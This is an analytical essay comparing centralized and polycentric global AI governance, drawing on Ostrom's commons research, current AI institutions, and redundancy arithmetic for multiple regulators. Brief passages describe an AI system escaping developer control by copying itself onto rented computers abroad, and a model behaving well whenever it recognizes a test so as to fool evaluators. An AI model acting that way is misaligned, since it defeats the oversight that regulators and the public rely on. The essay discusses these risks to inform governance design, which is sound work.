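# Polycentric and Decentralized Alternatives to Centralized Global AI Governance

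## What would governing AI without a single global regime look like?

AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and habits through which people try to steer how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is national, but companies offer the same models in many countries, and some of the harms people fear would cross borders. So since 2023, several prominent figures have called for a world body to oversee the technology. Others who take the same dangers seriously doubt that one global regime should manage them. They would spread the work over many institutions, including city and national governments, regional blocs, insurers, standards organizations and civil-society groups.

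The usual model for a global AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for an AI body of this kind, and so have Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders. In May 2023 the three proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment once a project passed some threshold of capability or computing power. The comparison has some force because building a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, takes scarce chips and a great deal of money, and inspectors could in principle find where it happens.

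In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Wyckoff (2025) reject these appeals, calling consolidation "premature and ill-suited". They consider it premature because the uses and risks of AI models are still shifting and governments have yet to find common ground. Time could resolve that objection, but not their second one, that a single body is ill-suited to governing a general-purpose technology whose risks range from privacy intrusions to bioweapons. They argue that no single body could master all of it, and that bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow a large central one. They prefer a "network of networks", in which governments, companies and experts form whatever coalition fits the task.

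Most of their evidence concerns the pace of technical change and the state of relations between the United States and China, so it supports the first objection better than the second. They also concede a good deal to the other side. Divergent national rules, they write, can harm oversight of risks that "do not stop at borders", and can let companies shop for the laxest regime. (Meta and Microsoft give money to the Brookings Institution, which published the piece. Brookings discloses this and denies that it affects the findings.)

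### Four definitions

In a centralized regime, one international body holds authority over an issue. Polycentric governance has many formally independent decision-making centers that take account of one another through competition, cooperation and conflict resolution. The idea owes much to the research of Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions on one issue with no hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, and Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, call it the standard way of describing AI governance.

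Polycentric governance is much more demanding than a regime complex, though the two are easily confused. Institutions that overlap form a regime complex even if they ignore or obstruct one another, but polycentric governance also requires them to adjust to what the others do. A defense of decentralization as a way to manage risk depends on both the overlap and the adjustment.

Catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large or irreversible that nobody can rely on trial and error to correct it. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, 28 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. The definition matters because much of the case for having many institutions rests on experiment. Kerry and colleagues expect some governance efforts to fail and others to succeed, and count this as a strength. That seems right for rules on labeling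 synthetic images, for example, where a bad rule does limited damage and a legislature can repeal it. Failure is much more worrying when the experiment is a country's only safeguard against an engineered pathogen.

### Degrees of centralization

Few proposals are fully centralized or fully decentralized. The most centralized arrangement would be a world agency that licenses frontier models, inspects their developers and punishes breaches. The IAEA has much less power than that. National regulators license reactors, the agency inspects under agreements that states have accepted, and a serious breach goes to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. Other international bodies have no authority over anyone's conduct, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research, and CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which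 pools money and equipment for joint work. Networks of national agencies that share methods are looser still. In the least centralized arrangement, governments legislate with no regard for each other, which is decentralization without polycentric governance.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) recounts scholars' proposals for AI versions of the IAEA, the IPCC and CERN. It also cites a survey by Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos, who found 47 proposals for international AI institutions and sorted them by function: building scientific consensus, setting norms or coordinating policy, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and distributing benefits. The right degree of centralization may differ for each function. For example, a person could consistently want one world body to handle emergencies and dozens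 of committees to write technical standards.

People also conflate three separate questions: how many bodies there are, whether they are public or private, and whether their rules are binding. A classification by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, which Natorski summarizes, separates these questions, which is useful because existing institutions combine the answers in different ways. ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that manages the internet's domain name system, is a single, private world body. The European Union's AI Act is binding public law, but only one law among many. The AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, come from governments but are not binding. Categories can also shift, since a voluntary standard gains legal weight when a statute relies on it, as the AI Act relies on standards for showing that a product complies.

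An argument against a world agency is not necessarily an argument for letting companies regulate themselves, and a forum that includes every state may have no power. Taking part in a negotiation also does not give companies and civil society the same influence as governments. Natorski finds that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, bargaining and implementation, even in processes described as open to all stakeholders.

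### The institutions of late 2026

The world has many AI institutions and no centralized regime. The nearest thing to a universal forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 and drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, describes the Dialogue as a place for governments to compare existing processes, not a replacement for them. It found very little in delegations' statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology. Support for the Dialogue is also uneven. The United States objected at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance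 Reveals*.

Alongside the Dialogue, the UN has a scientific panel of 40 independent experts. The panel warned in its first report that safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* highlights the panel's further warning that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. Catastrophic risk raises this same difficulty, and a world body would face it as much as a network would.

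The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 and 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*. On 6 November China became the first to ratify the agreement, and preparations for full operation continue. The agreement provides for a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European standardization project in China, lists WAICO's priorities as building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and supporting the UN's role. None of these would require a developer to test a model or withhold it. SESEC leaves open whether members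 will get real pluralism or adopt Chinese-led standards.

Guey and colleagues tried to measure how WAICO differs from its neighbors. They read the founding documents of fifteen AI governance institutions and instruments, scored the emphasis on each of several principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU's AI Act scores −2 on the index, the UN's Dialogue and panel 0, and WAICO +2. According to the study, no established body before WAICO was open to every state without a test of shared values and also put development first. That claim seems sound, but the index is cruder. Because it subtracts one group of principles from the other, a document that stresses both scores near the middle, as does one that stresses neither. It also scores wording, which is a poor guide to whether an institution could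 do anything about a dangerous model.

Of the current arrangements, the EU's AI Act has the most legal force. It regulates "high-risk" uses of AI as well as general-purpose models, and it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. The network of national evaluation institutes, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, has no legal force. Its members develop tests for advanced models and try to align their methods. China joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the later Seoul declaration, and set up its own network of universities and research institutes.

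Regional forums make up much of the rest. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) summarizes a Cambridge study of 327 documents from four of them: the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the G20. The researchers argue that different tools, such as supervised trials in one region and representative datasets in another, can achieve equivalent safety and accountability. If so, identical rules would be unnecessary. But policy documents and press releases mostly record intentions, so they cannot establish that the outcomes were equivalent.

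| Institution | Who belongs | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Dialogue open to all UN members; panel of 40 independent experts | None; discussion and assessment |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya; the 37 on the August list included no EU state, nor the United States, Britain, Japan or India | A treaty among members, with no rules for developers among its priorities |
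| EU AI Act | The 27 EU states | Binding law |
| Network of evaluation institutes | At its launch in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States | None; shared methods |
| APEC | 21 Pacific economies, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan | Voluntary |
| ASEAN | 11 Southeast Asian states | Voluntary guide |
| African Union | 55 African states | Continental strategy, not binding on developers |
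| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Voluntary |

The memberships overlap considerably. Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the evaluation network, and seven of the eleven ASEAN states had signed up to WAICO by early August. Whether the institutions also adjust to one another is less clear. Kerry and colleagues give a good example of such adjustment, which began in the G7 group of wealthy democracies. Japan proposed a study of AI there in 2016, the OECD developed the work into its 2019 principles, and the G20 drew on those. After the release of ChatGPT, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced models, and the OECD built a system for companies to report how they are implementing it. Each body built on another's work, which is polycentric governance in the full sense, although the resulting principles, code and reporting were all voluntary. Guey and colleagues instead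 see WAICO as a case of dissatisfied states building a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones.

The United States and China meet in the UN, the G20 and APEC, none of which has binding rules for AI developers. The two governments have also taken up a proposal for a direct dialogue on AI risk, which followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice and avoid anything like arms control.

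### Three test cases

Three kinds of disaster make good tests of these arrangements, because each crosses borders by a different route.

One risk is that a small group misuses a model, perhaps to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Kerry and colleagues point out that the protein-folding AI that helps chemists discover drugs could also help someone develop a bioweapon. The developer, the attackers and the victims may all be in different countries, and a pathogen would spread to other countries. The problem is worse with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The attackers don't need an account with the developer, and a government that later tightens its rules cannot recall the copies.

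A developer might also lose control of a system, meaning that it acts against the developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop or correct it. An expert panel convened by the British government reported in January 2025 that developers still understood little about how their general-purpose models operate, which makes such behavior hard to predict or repair. A system with internet access could act through rented computers in several jurisdictions, or copy itself onto them. The authorities there would have to decide whether to shut machines down, but one company and its home government might hold the information they needed.

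Racing between rival developers is different again because it can cause harm without anyone intending it or breaking a rule. Each developer cuts its safety testing short because it expects the others to do so and would lose ground if it alone took more time. A government can order its own companies to slow down, but if companies elsewhere carry on, its own fall behind and the country gains little safety. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). A law that slowed every developer in one of these countries would leave developers in the other free to continue.

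## When do polycentric systems work?

The theory of polycentric governance began as a defense of American suburbs. In the 1950s, many scholars of city government thought metropolitan areas had far too many small municipalities and special districts, and wanted to merge them into one large government. Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that nobody should judge this arrangement harmful before studying how it worked. They called it a polycentric political system. They wrote that whether its formally independent centers really adjust to one another is an empirical question, and the means of adjustment they listed included central mechanisms for settling conflicts.

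The theory had a place for central authority from the start. Vincent Ostrom and his two coauthors thought each public service had its own proper scale. A neighborhood can plan a playground, but Pasadena could not clear its own smog because it hung over much of southern California. That job passed to county districts and increasingly to the state. They also saw how independent units could all fail to act. A town that enforces pollution rules handicaps its own firms, so each town excuses its inaction by pointing to its neighbors. They thought sanctions might be needed to hold a joint effort together when its costs and benefits fell unevenly.

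### Water and police

Vincent's wife Elinor, who shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics, spent decades testing these ideas. Her published Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010), describes the early fieldwork. She studied a coastal groundwater basin in California where so many producers were pumping water that seawater was seeping in. Private water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents argued about it in a water association, in court and before the legislature, and campaigned for a special district to replenish the basin. She and other researchers studied water agencies across the state in the 1960s and found that many had worked out productive arrangements without a clear hierarchy. She gives three reasons: small and medium-sized cities monitored performance and costs better than large ones, dissatisfied residents could move elsewhere, and a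 small community could buy services from a larger producer and switch if it was unhappy.

The police studies of the 1970s were closer to a controlled comparison. Researchers tested reformers' claim that big departments would be more efficient by comparing large and small departments serving similar neighborhoods, first in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis and then in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large centralized department did better across their indicators. A further study of 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated one another's services. The most efficient departments also produced more for the same inputs in areas that had many departments. Radio communication and crime laboratories, however, were more efficient in areas with only a few producers, so the best arrangement had many patrol forces and a few shared laboratories.

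These studies are good evidence against the idea that having many authorities must lead to chaos. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the cities had advantages that countries lack. California's courts settled the conflicting claims to groundwater, and every police department worked under state and federal law. The benefits of good policing also stay mostly in the town that pays for it. Residents who dislike the local service can move to the next suburb, but people at risk from a foreign developer's model cannot escape the risk by choosing another developer.

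### Lasting commons

Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems. It is hard to keep people away from them, and whatever one person takes leaves less for the rest. The standard theory predicted that users would ruin such a resource unless a government controlled it or somebody owned it. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found enough comparable detail on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. She hoped to identify the rules that led to success, but the variety defeated her. The groups had 27 kinds of rule about who could join and 112 about who could harvest what, and no particular rule worked everywhere. So she looked for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked, and arrived at eight "design principles":

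1. The boundaries of the resource, and of the group entitled to use it, are clear.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Users, or people answerable to them, monitor both the resource and one another's behavior.
5. Sanctions are graduated, starting very low and rising for repeat offenders.
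6. People have quick, cheap and local ways to resolve disputes.
7. The government recognizes the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several nested layers.

According to Ostrom, Michael Cox and colleagues later reviewed more than 100 studies and found that two-thirds supported the principles. There is also some evidence that outsiders do harm when they ignore local rules. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues describe a modern irrigation system that Nepal's government built to replace five that farmers had made from mud, stone and trees. The new system never reliably supplied more than two of the villages that the old ones had served.

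Only the eighth of Ostrom's principles is directly about polycentric governance. A village that runs its own fishery well shows that people can govern themselves without a state, but not that many separate authorities can coordinate. People who cite Ostrom in support of decentralized AI governance often need to show that such coordination is possible, and her evidence for that is weaker.

### Trust and repeated contact

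To find out why some groups cooperate, Ostrom and her colleagues ran laboratory games. Each of eight players received *e* tokens and divided them between a safe investment, which paid a fixed amount *w* per token, and a shared one that stood in for the fishery. A player who put *xᵢ* tokens into the shared investment earned

payoff = *w*(*e* − *xᵢ*) + (*xᵢ* / *X*) × *F*(*X*)

where *X* is the number of tokens that all eight players put in and *F*(*X*) is the total return on them. Each extra token gives a player a larger share of the return but makes everyone else's tokens worth less. Game theory predicts that selfish players will invest 8 tokens each, or 64 in all, although they would earn considerably more with a total of 36. Players who could not communicate did even worse than the prediction. Once they could talk face to face, their earnings rose sharply, even though nobody could enforce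 a promise.

Punishment alone was less useful. When players could pay to fine one another, they did it so often that the costs outweighed the gains. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the optimum. In a similar experiment with Colombian villagers, some could talk, while others faced an official limit on what they took from a forest, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round. Those under the official limit took more than those who had talked, which is a reason for concern about a weak international inspectorate. But strangers who cannot communicate behave roughly as the pessimistic theory predicts.

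Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, list five conditions that make successful governance of a commons more likely. Information about the resource and its users is easy to gather and check. The resource, the technology and the number of users change at a moderate pace. Users meet often and know one another. They can easily keep outsiders away. They also support monitoring and enforcement. Dietz and his colleagues remark that few places in the world meet all five conditions.

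The paper also gives examples that support both local and global rule-making. Maine's lobster fishers helped shape the rules for their fishery and largely obey them. The state's ground fish declined badly under top-down management based on models the fishers did not believe. But one of the paper's clearest successes is a global treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Their concentration in the atmosphere stopped climbing within years, while carbon dioxide kept rising.

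### Ostrom's argument about climate

Climate change is a hard case for polycentric governance, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) argued that governments and others should act at every level anyway.

She began by disputing the assumption that nobody will cut emissions until a world authority forces them to. Decades of research on smaller commons had shown that people often make sacrifices for a joint benefit if they are well informed and trust others to do their part. She argued that enforcement also depends on trust, because it is much cheaper when most people comply willingly.

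Her next premise was that cutting emissions also brings local benefits. A family that insulates its house has lower bills, and a city that reduces traffic has cleaner air. These benefits give families and cities a reason to act even if others do nothing and their own cuts have no effect on the climate. I think her argument depends mostly on this premise, and that it is the hardest one to apply to other risks.

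She also expected different policies to teach people what worked. Representatives of 18 large cities met in London in 2005 and looked at that city's charge on vehicles entering the center. Ten American states auctioned emission permits, which generated information about how to run such a market. Feedback and incentives helped students at Oberlin College cut their dormitories' electricity use by 32%.

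Finally, she wrote that a treaty major emitters would enforce was going to take a long time, and that doing nothing in the meantime "maximizes the risk involved for everyone". Early action would not be wasted, because any treaty would need the same cities, companies and agencies to cut emissions.

Ostrom conceded five problems with all this:

- Leakage: a factory moves to a place with weaker rules, or restrictions on logging in one forest raise timber prices and encourage logging in another.
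- Inconsistent policies: a company that develops clean technology may find that it fits the rules of too few regions to repay the investment.
- Inadequate certification: the people who verify emission cuts may be unqualified or careless.
- Gaming: companies exploit the rules for credits. Some appear to have made a potent greenhouse gas mainly so that others would pay them to destroy it.
- Free riding: some governments and companies let others bear the cost.

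Her evidence for the certification problem was a study of 93 randomly chosen projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, which gave credits for emission cuts in developing countries. She knew the study through a paper by Sovacool and Brown. The study found that in most cases the consultants lacked the necessary knowledge, were overworked, did not follow instructions and spent only a few hours on each project. The gaming example comes from the same mechanism, where credits for destroying that one gas made up almost 30% of the market. A global treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, created the mechanism, so these problems are not unique to decentralized systems, and a world body that depended on poor auditors would have the same trouble.

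Ostrom called global efforts "a necessary part of the long-term solution" and warned that self-organized systems were no panacea. She criticized people who treated a treaty as the only thing worth working on, but she never offered polycentric governance as a replacement for one.

### The record since 2010

She admitted that the actions she described had not yet greatly reduced global emissions. More than 1,000 American mayors had pledged cuts of at least 5% from 1990 levels, but such pledges are easy to make.

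The 2015 Paris Agreement is fairly polycentric. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The European Union's emissions have fallen well below their 2010 level. Solar power, which a few governments subsidized heavily while it was expensive, is now cheap enough that countries install it out of self-interest. Even so, the world emits more greenhouse gas than it did in 2010, and the United States has left the agreement twice. On this record, Ostrom was right that waiting would have been a mistake. Local and national efforts have made a substantial difference, though not enough to make total emissions fall. The example of solar power also suggests that decentralized action works best when one place's effort makes action cheaper for everyone else.

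Research on polycentric governance in general is less conclusive than the idea's popularity suggests. *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* (Baldwin et al., 2023) collected 179 empirical articles and examined 112 closely. About half of the 112 assessed performance, with mixed results. Nearly a dozen found that polycentric systems gave people room to experiment and learn, but at least a dozen reported high coordination costs. Other studies found systems that adapted badly or left out marginalized groups. Most of the studies covered two years or less, so they offer little evidence on whether polycentric systems learn over time, supposedly one of their main strengths. Baldwin and colleagues also point out that scholars chose cases that interested them, so counting successes and failures would not show how often polycentric governance works.

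One study in their review found that polycentric governance worked well where different levels of government, such as national and local, had inconsistent policies, but less well for problems that spanned jurisdictions at the same level. This seems especially relevant to AI, where the hardest coordination is between national governments, which are at the same level and have no authority above them.

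### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Ostrom's principles concern resources that people can use up, and AI risk isn't one of those. In *Design Principles for Global Commons*, Stern (2011) considered whether the principles also apply to the risks of emerging technologies and concluded that they are valid well beyond local commons but need some modification. Four questions matter most for AI.

In a fishery, the users who overfish are the ones who later go without fish. Frontier models have few developers, which ought to make cooperation easier, but most of the people they put at risk are outside the group. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives developers' voluntary safety commitments failing grades on this point. The companies define the risks and choose the tests, and the people affected have no practical way to contest a release, which violates the third design principle.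 An agreement among developers could therefore suit all of them and still leave everyone else exposed. Open-weight models add a further problem, because their group of users has no boundary.

Whether developers can monitor one another depends on what they are looking for. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that large computing clusters are relatively easy to measure. It is much harder for outsiders to see what a model can do before its release, or whether the developer tested it honestly. Rivals have commercial reasons to keep such things secret, and governments have military ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a partial workaround in which each frontier developer would publish a map of who controls its decisions and a register of those decisions. Competitors would learn about its governance without learning how to copy its models. This would help,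 but someone would have to check that the register was accurate, and the paper acknowledges that an agreement among the developers would not bind them. It also warns that the public is least likely to see records of military and intelligence systems, which the paper considers the most likely source of irreversible harm.

Caution sometimes benefits the developer that exercises it. A developer that protects its models from theft keeps its own property safe, and business customers want software that does not misbehave, so companies would probably do a fair amount of this work without any agreement. But when a developer tests whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, it bears the cost and the delay, while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, many of them abroad. There is no equivalent of the lower heating bill. The situation is closer to that of the 1961 towns that would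 not enforce pollution rules because their neighbors didn't, and it is worse if one careless developer can undo the caution of the rest.

Finally, a polycentric system works only if people can survive its errors. Ostrom and colleagues reasoned that when separate groups learn by trial and error, each is still as likely to make a mistake, but together they are much less likely to ruin every resource in a region. This holds when failures stay local. A bad irrigation rule in one valley may ruin a harvest there, and farmers in the next valley can learn from it, whereas an engineered pathogen would spread to both. Countries can therefore experiment with rules for everyday harms, but experiments on catastrophic risk are reasonable only if they test ways to add protection, so that a failed one leaves people no worse off than before.

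AI also falls short on two of the conditions that Dietz and colleagues set out. The technology changes quickly, and locally developed governance often fails when change is rapid, whereas many successful commons had generations to refine their rules. Frequent face-to-face contact is easy to arrange among a few developers in one country but much harder between American and Chinese developers, where trust is most needed.

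### Open AI communities

Some scholars have applied the principles to groups that build AI together. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) mentions earlier applications to Wikipedia and to the volunteers behind Drupal, a program for running websites.

Garrido-Merchán rates communities that share data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy against the principles. His best example among models is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an open scientific collaboration trained on a publicly funded supercomputer. He rates it strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring. He rates graduated sanctions among the weakest points across the field, because a community can do little short of expulsion about a member who takes without contributing. He also argues that publishing a model's weights does not make the model a commons if one company still controls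 the data and computers needed to build the next one. He says the ratings are his own judgments, and they do not measure results.

Lozano Paredes (2025), in *Governing the Ungovernable*, looks at three organizations. Prime Intellect coordinates computers around the world to train models, and its participants vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. EleutherAI began as an online chat group with no constitution or formal membership, whose volunteers set out to reproduce leading models in public. Hugging Face is a company that hosts hundreds of thousands of models, setting some rules itself and leaving others to its users. Lozano Paredes believes these cases show that decentralized private governance can complement state regulation or even substitute for it.

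The evidence does not support the claim that polycentric governance can substitute for centralized governance. He reports how the three make decisions but not whether those decisions prevented any harm. After his talk about them, a regulatory scholar asked whether people were doomed if AI is as hard to grasp as he describes. He replied that polycentric governance can work, but he writes that the more honest answer is that he doesn't know. The three also fit the principles loosely. EleutherAI had no clear boundary around its members, and token voting excludes people who bear a risk but own no tokens.

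More importantly, these communities mostly govern the making and sharing of AI. A fishery succeeds when its members limit their catch, but an open AI project usually succeeds when more people use what it has made. Ostrom's principles may well help the project attract contributors, maintain its software and settle arguments. Controlling misuse is a separate task, and expulsion, the usual sanction, does not work for it. A fishery can stop a rule-breaker from fishing, but an open AI community cannot take back a model that an expelled member has already downloaded.

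## Are many regulators safer from error than one?

Regulators make mistakes. When there are several, as with separate fisheries, people can compare their rules, and a bad rule does not bind everyone. A company that wants lenient treatment also has to win over several regulators instead of one. This argument for having many regulators does not depend on the conditions Ostrom found in successful commons.

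The last point concerns regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *When Decentralization Fails*, the Cosmos Institute wants medical licensing bodies, malpractice insurers and procurement officers each to set their own conditions for using AI, so that developers would have to "satisfy many masters rather than capturing one regulator". It makes an exception for frontier model security and dangerous capability thresholds, which it thinks need some coordination within or between states. Its argument therefore applies mostly to how doctors, companies and agencies use AI, and much less to catastrophic risk.

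### What older regimes suggest

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other international regimes. They weighed six considerations, two of which favor a central body.

One argument for a central authority is political power. Without one, treaties can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol saved the ozone layer partly by encouraging industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment to fix this. The other argument is efficiency, which also affects who can take part. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings and reports, and poorer countries struggle to keep up with them. Civil-society groups that follow AI already struggle to keep up in the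 same way.

One argument against centralization is that large institutions are slow to set up and can be brittle afterward. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and his colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, though they add that powerful interests can also afford to send people to every forum, which weakens this argument. Stricter agreements also attract fewer members, which forces a trade-off between breadth and depth. Negotiators kept the legal obligations in the Paris Agreement light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval.

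Forum shopping and policy coordination could each favor either centralized or decentralized governance. Forum shopping means choosing, among overlapping bodies, the one whose rules suit the chooser best. Rich countries moved the dispute over intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, and they got a treaty banning the weapons. A central body makes policy coordination easier, though scattered institutions sometimes manage it on their own. The WTO grew out of an earlier agreement and many regional and bilateral deals, after decades of delay and forum shopping.

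Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of a central body matters more than centralization itself, and that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better efforts. This seems right, but their examples show only that each problem can happen, not how often it does. Most of the examples also concern whether institutions can agree and act. It is a separate question whether several institutions are more likely than one to notice a dangerous flaw, and reliability researchers have thought about it for much longer.

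### The arithmetic of redundancy

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who considered it waste. Acquisition Talk's blog post *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his main claim that, with enough redundancy, an organization can be more reliable than any of its parts. Landau took this from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved it for machines. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces an example from Jonathan Bendor, a later writer on redundancy in government, of a car with separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, two will fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000.

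Suppose five regulators examine an AI model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. Nobody would trust any of them alone, but if their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the flaw is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

The trouble is the word "independent". Let *c* be the chance of a shared failure that blinds every regulator at once, and *q* the chance that a regulator misses the flaw for reasons of its own. With *n* regulators,

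chance that all miss the flaw = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *qⁿ*

If half of each regulator's failures have a shared cause, *c* is 10%. Each regulator still misses 20% of flaws in total, so *q* is about 11%. The chance that all five miss a given flaw is then about 10%, roughly 300 times the earlier figure.

| Regulators | No shared failures | A tenth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
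| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

In the last column, a second regulator helps considerably, but a fifth hardly helps. Making the regulators less alike would help far more than adding another of the same kind.

AI regulators rely on much of the same evidence. Most of what they know about a new model comes from its developer, and they use many of the same benchmarks and a small pool of outside evaluators who work with several leading companies. A model that behaved well whenever it recognized a test could fool all of them. The shared methods of the national evaluation institutes make results easier to compare, but also make the institutes more likely to all miss the same thing. There is no good estimate of how much of the regulators' error is shared, but half does not seem pessimistic.

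The calculation also assumes that one regulator's discovery is enough to prevent the harm. That would be true if each regulator could block a release worldwide, or if the others acted on its warning. If one lax regulator is enough to let the harm through, adding regulators makes harm more likely. Giving every regulator a veto, however, would also block more safe models. If each of the five wrongly rejects 5% of safe models, about 23% will face at least one rejection, again assuming independence.

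Landau himself recommended that agencies follow competing strategies "both simultaneously and separately", because nobody can tell whether a plan was the best one without something to compare it with (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). Five regulators who copy one another's rules also lose this basis for comparison.

### When extra safeguards backfire

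Shared failures limit what redundancy can achieve. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra safeguard can even make people less safe. He wrote the paper after the September 11 attacks, when experts were urging the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites.

His first reason is that a new component can cause the others to fail. To illustrate, he assumes that 40% of jet engine failures, such as fires, disable every other engine. If each engine has a 1% chance of failing on a flight (far higher than in reality) and the plane can fly on one, it loses all power on 1% of flights with a single engine, 0.8% with two, and 1.2% with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the burning engine is a guard secretly working for the terrorists. For AI, it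 might be a regulator with poor security, since every agency that holds a copy of a model's parameters is another place from which a spy could steal them.

Sagan's second reason is shirking. Adding a second brake circuit does not make the first work less well, but people may work less hard if they expect a colleague to catch the problem. An agency might do a cursory review because a larger one abroad is also looking, and afterward it may be hard to say which was responsible.

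The third is overcompensation, meaning that people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal from working. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. Farnam Street's long extract from Sagan also includes other explanations. The official inquiry emphasized pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed NASA's rules for deciding which risks were acceptable. Whichever explanation is right, the managers were wrong to count on the second seal, because the cold stiffened both.

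How much these effects matter is uncertain. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) showed that Sagan's model of shirking is very sensitive to its assumptions. Sagan assumed that each additional guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, which starts at 75%, so a force of six is worthless. When Bunn changed the subtraction to a 15% proportional cut, the force became much more effective than Sagan's ever was and never collapsed. With a 5% cut, effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. Bunn also pointed out that guards who feel outnumbered may run away, so a larger force could make each guard more useful. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* partially supported Sagan. Infiltrators made security decline as the force grew, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation on its own did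 not.

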